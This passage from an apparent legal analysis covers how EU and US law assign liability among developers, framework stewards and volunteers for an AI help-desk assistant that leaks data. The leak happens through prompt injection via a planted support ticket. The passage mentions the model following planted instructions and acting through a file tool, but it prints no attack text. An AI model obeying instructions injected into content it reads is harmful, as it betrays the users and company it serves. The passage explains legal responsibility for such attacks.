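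Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These developers must test their models against attacks, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure. A developer could do all of this properly and still supply a model that sometimes follows the instructions in a planted ticket.

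### The help desk under all three laws

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that built the assistant for its own staff | Outside | Manufacturer | Probably no high-risk duties |
| Software company that sells the assistant for installation | Manufacturer of the whole | Manufacturer | Probably no high-risk duties |
| Developer that rents out the model | Usually outside for the hosted model alone | Possibly liable as a component maker | Documentation duties, and more for the most capable models |
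| Organisation behind the open-source framework | Steward, or manufacturer if it makes money from the framework | Possibly liable if it supplies the framework commercially | No specific duties |
| Volunteer who gave the file tool away | Outside | Outside | No specific duties |

Volunteers are the only party that all three laws largely exempt, although their tools are the most likely to appear in the CVE record. These facts are consistent because the record identifies the software that people need to update, while the laws put most of the burden on businesses that profit from the product and can insure themselves. A court would apply the Directive's test of defectiveness and would not be bound by the choice a CNA had made under its own rules.

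### The United States

Few American rulings or statutes bear on defects shared between suppliers, and the main ones were not written with prompt injection in mind.

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold the US Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, but other companies supplied the asbestos that allegedly harmed sailors. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. By analogy, the supplier of a framework that can't work without a language model might have to warn about planted instructions. But the ruling covers only maritime law, and the supplier could reply that developers already know the danger.

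In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company and Google over the death of her son, who had used the company's language-model chatbot. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed claims against Google to proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component and helped integrate it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had done so. The case concerned what a chatbot said to its user rather than an attack by an outsider, but it shows that a court may accept, at least at an early stage, that a model's supplier can be liable alongside the company that built the application.

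A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence that someone else was at fault. In the help desk example, the company could not argue that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that the model's developer or the tool's author was at fault.

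Recovering money from either supplier would depend heavily on contracts. The MIT License, which many open-source projects use, provides software "as is" and disclaims its authors' liability. A company that compensated its customers after a leak through such a tool would probably bear the cost itself, unless its contract with another supplier let it recover the money.
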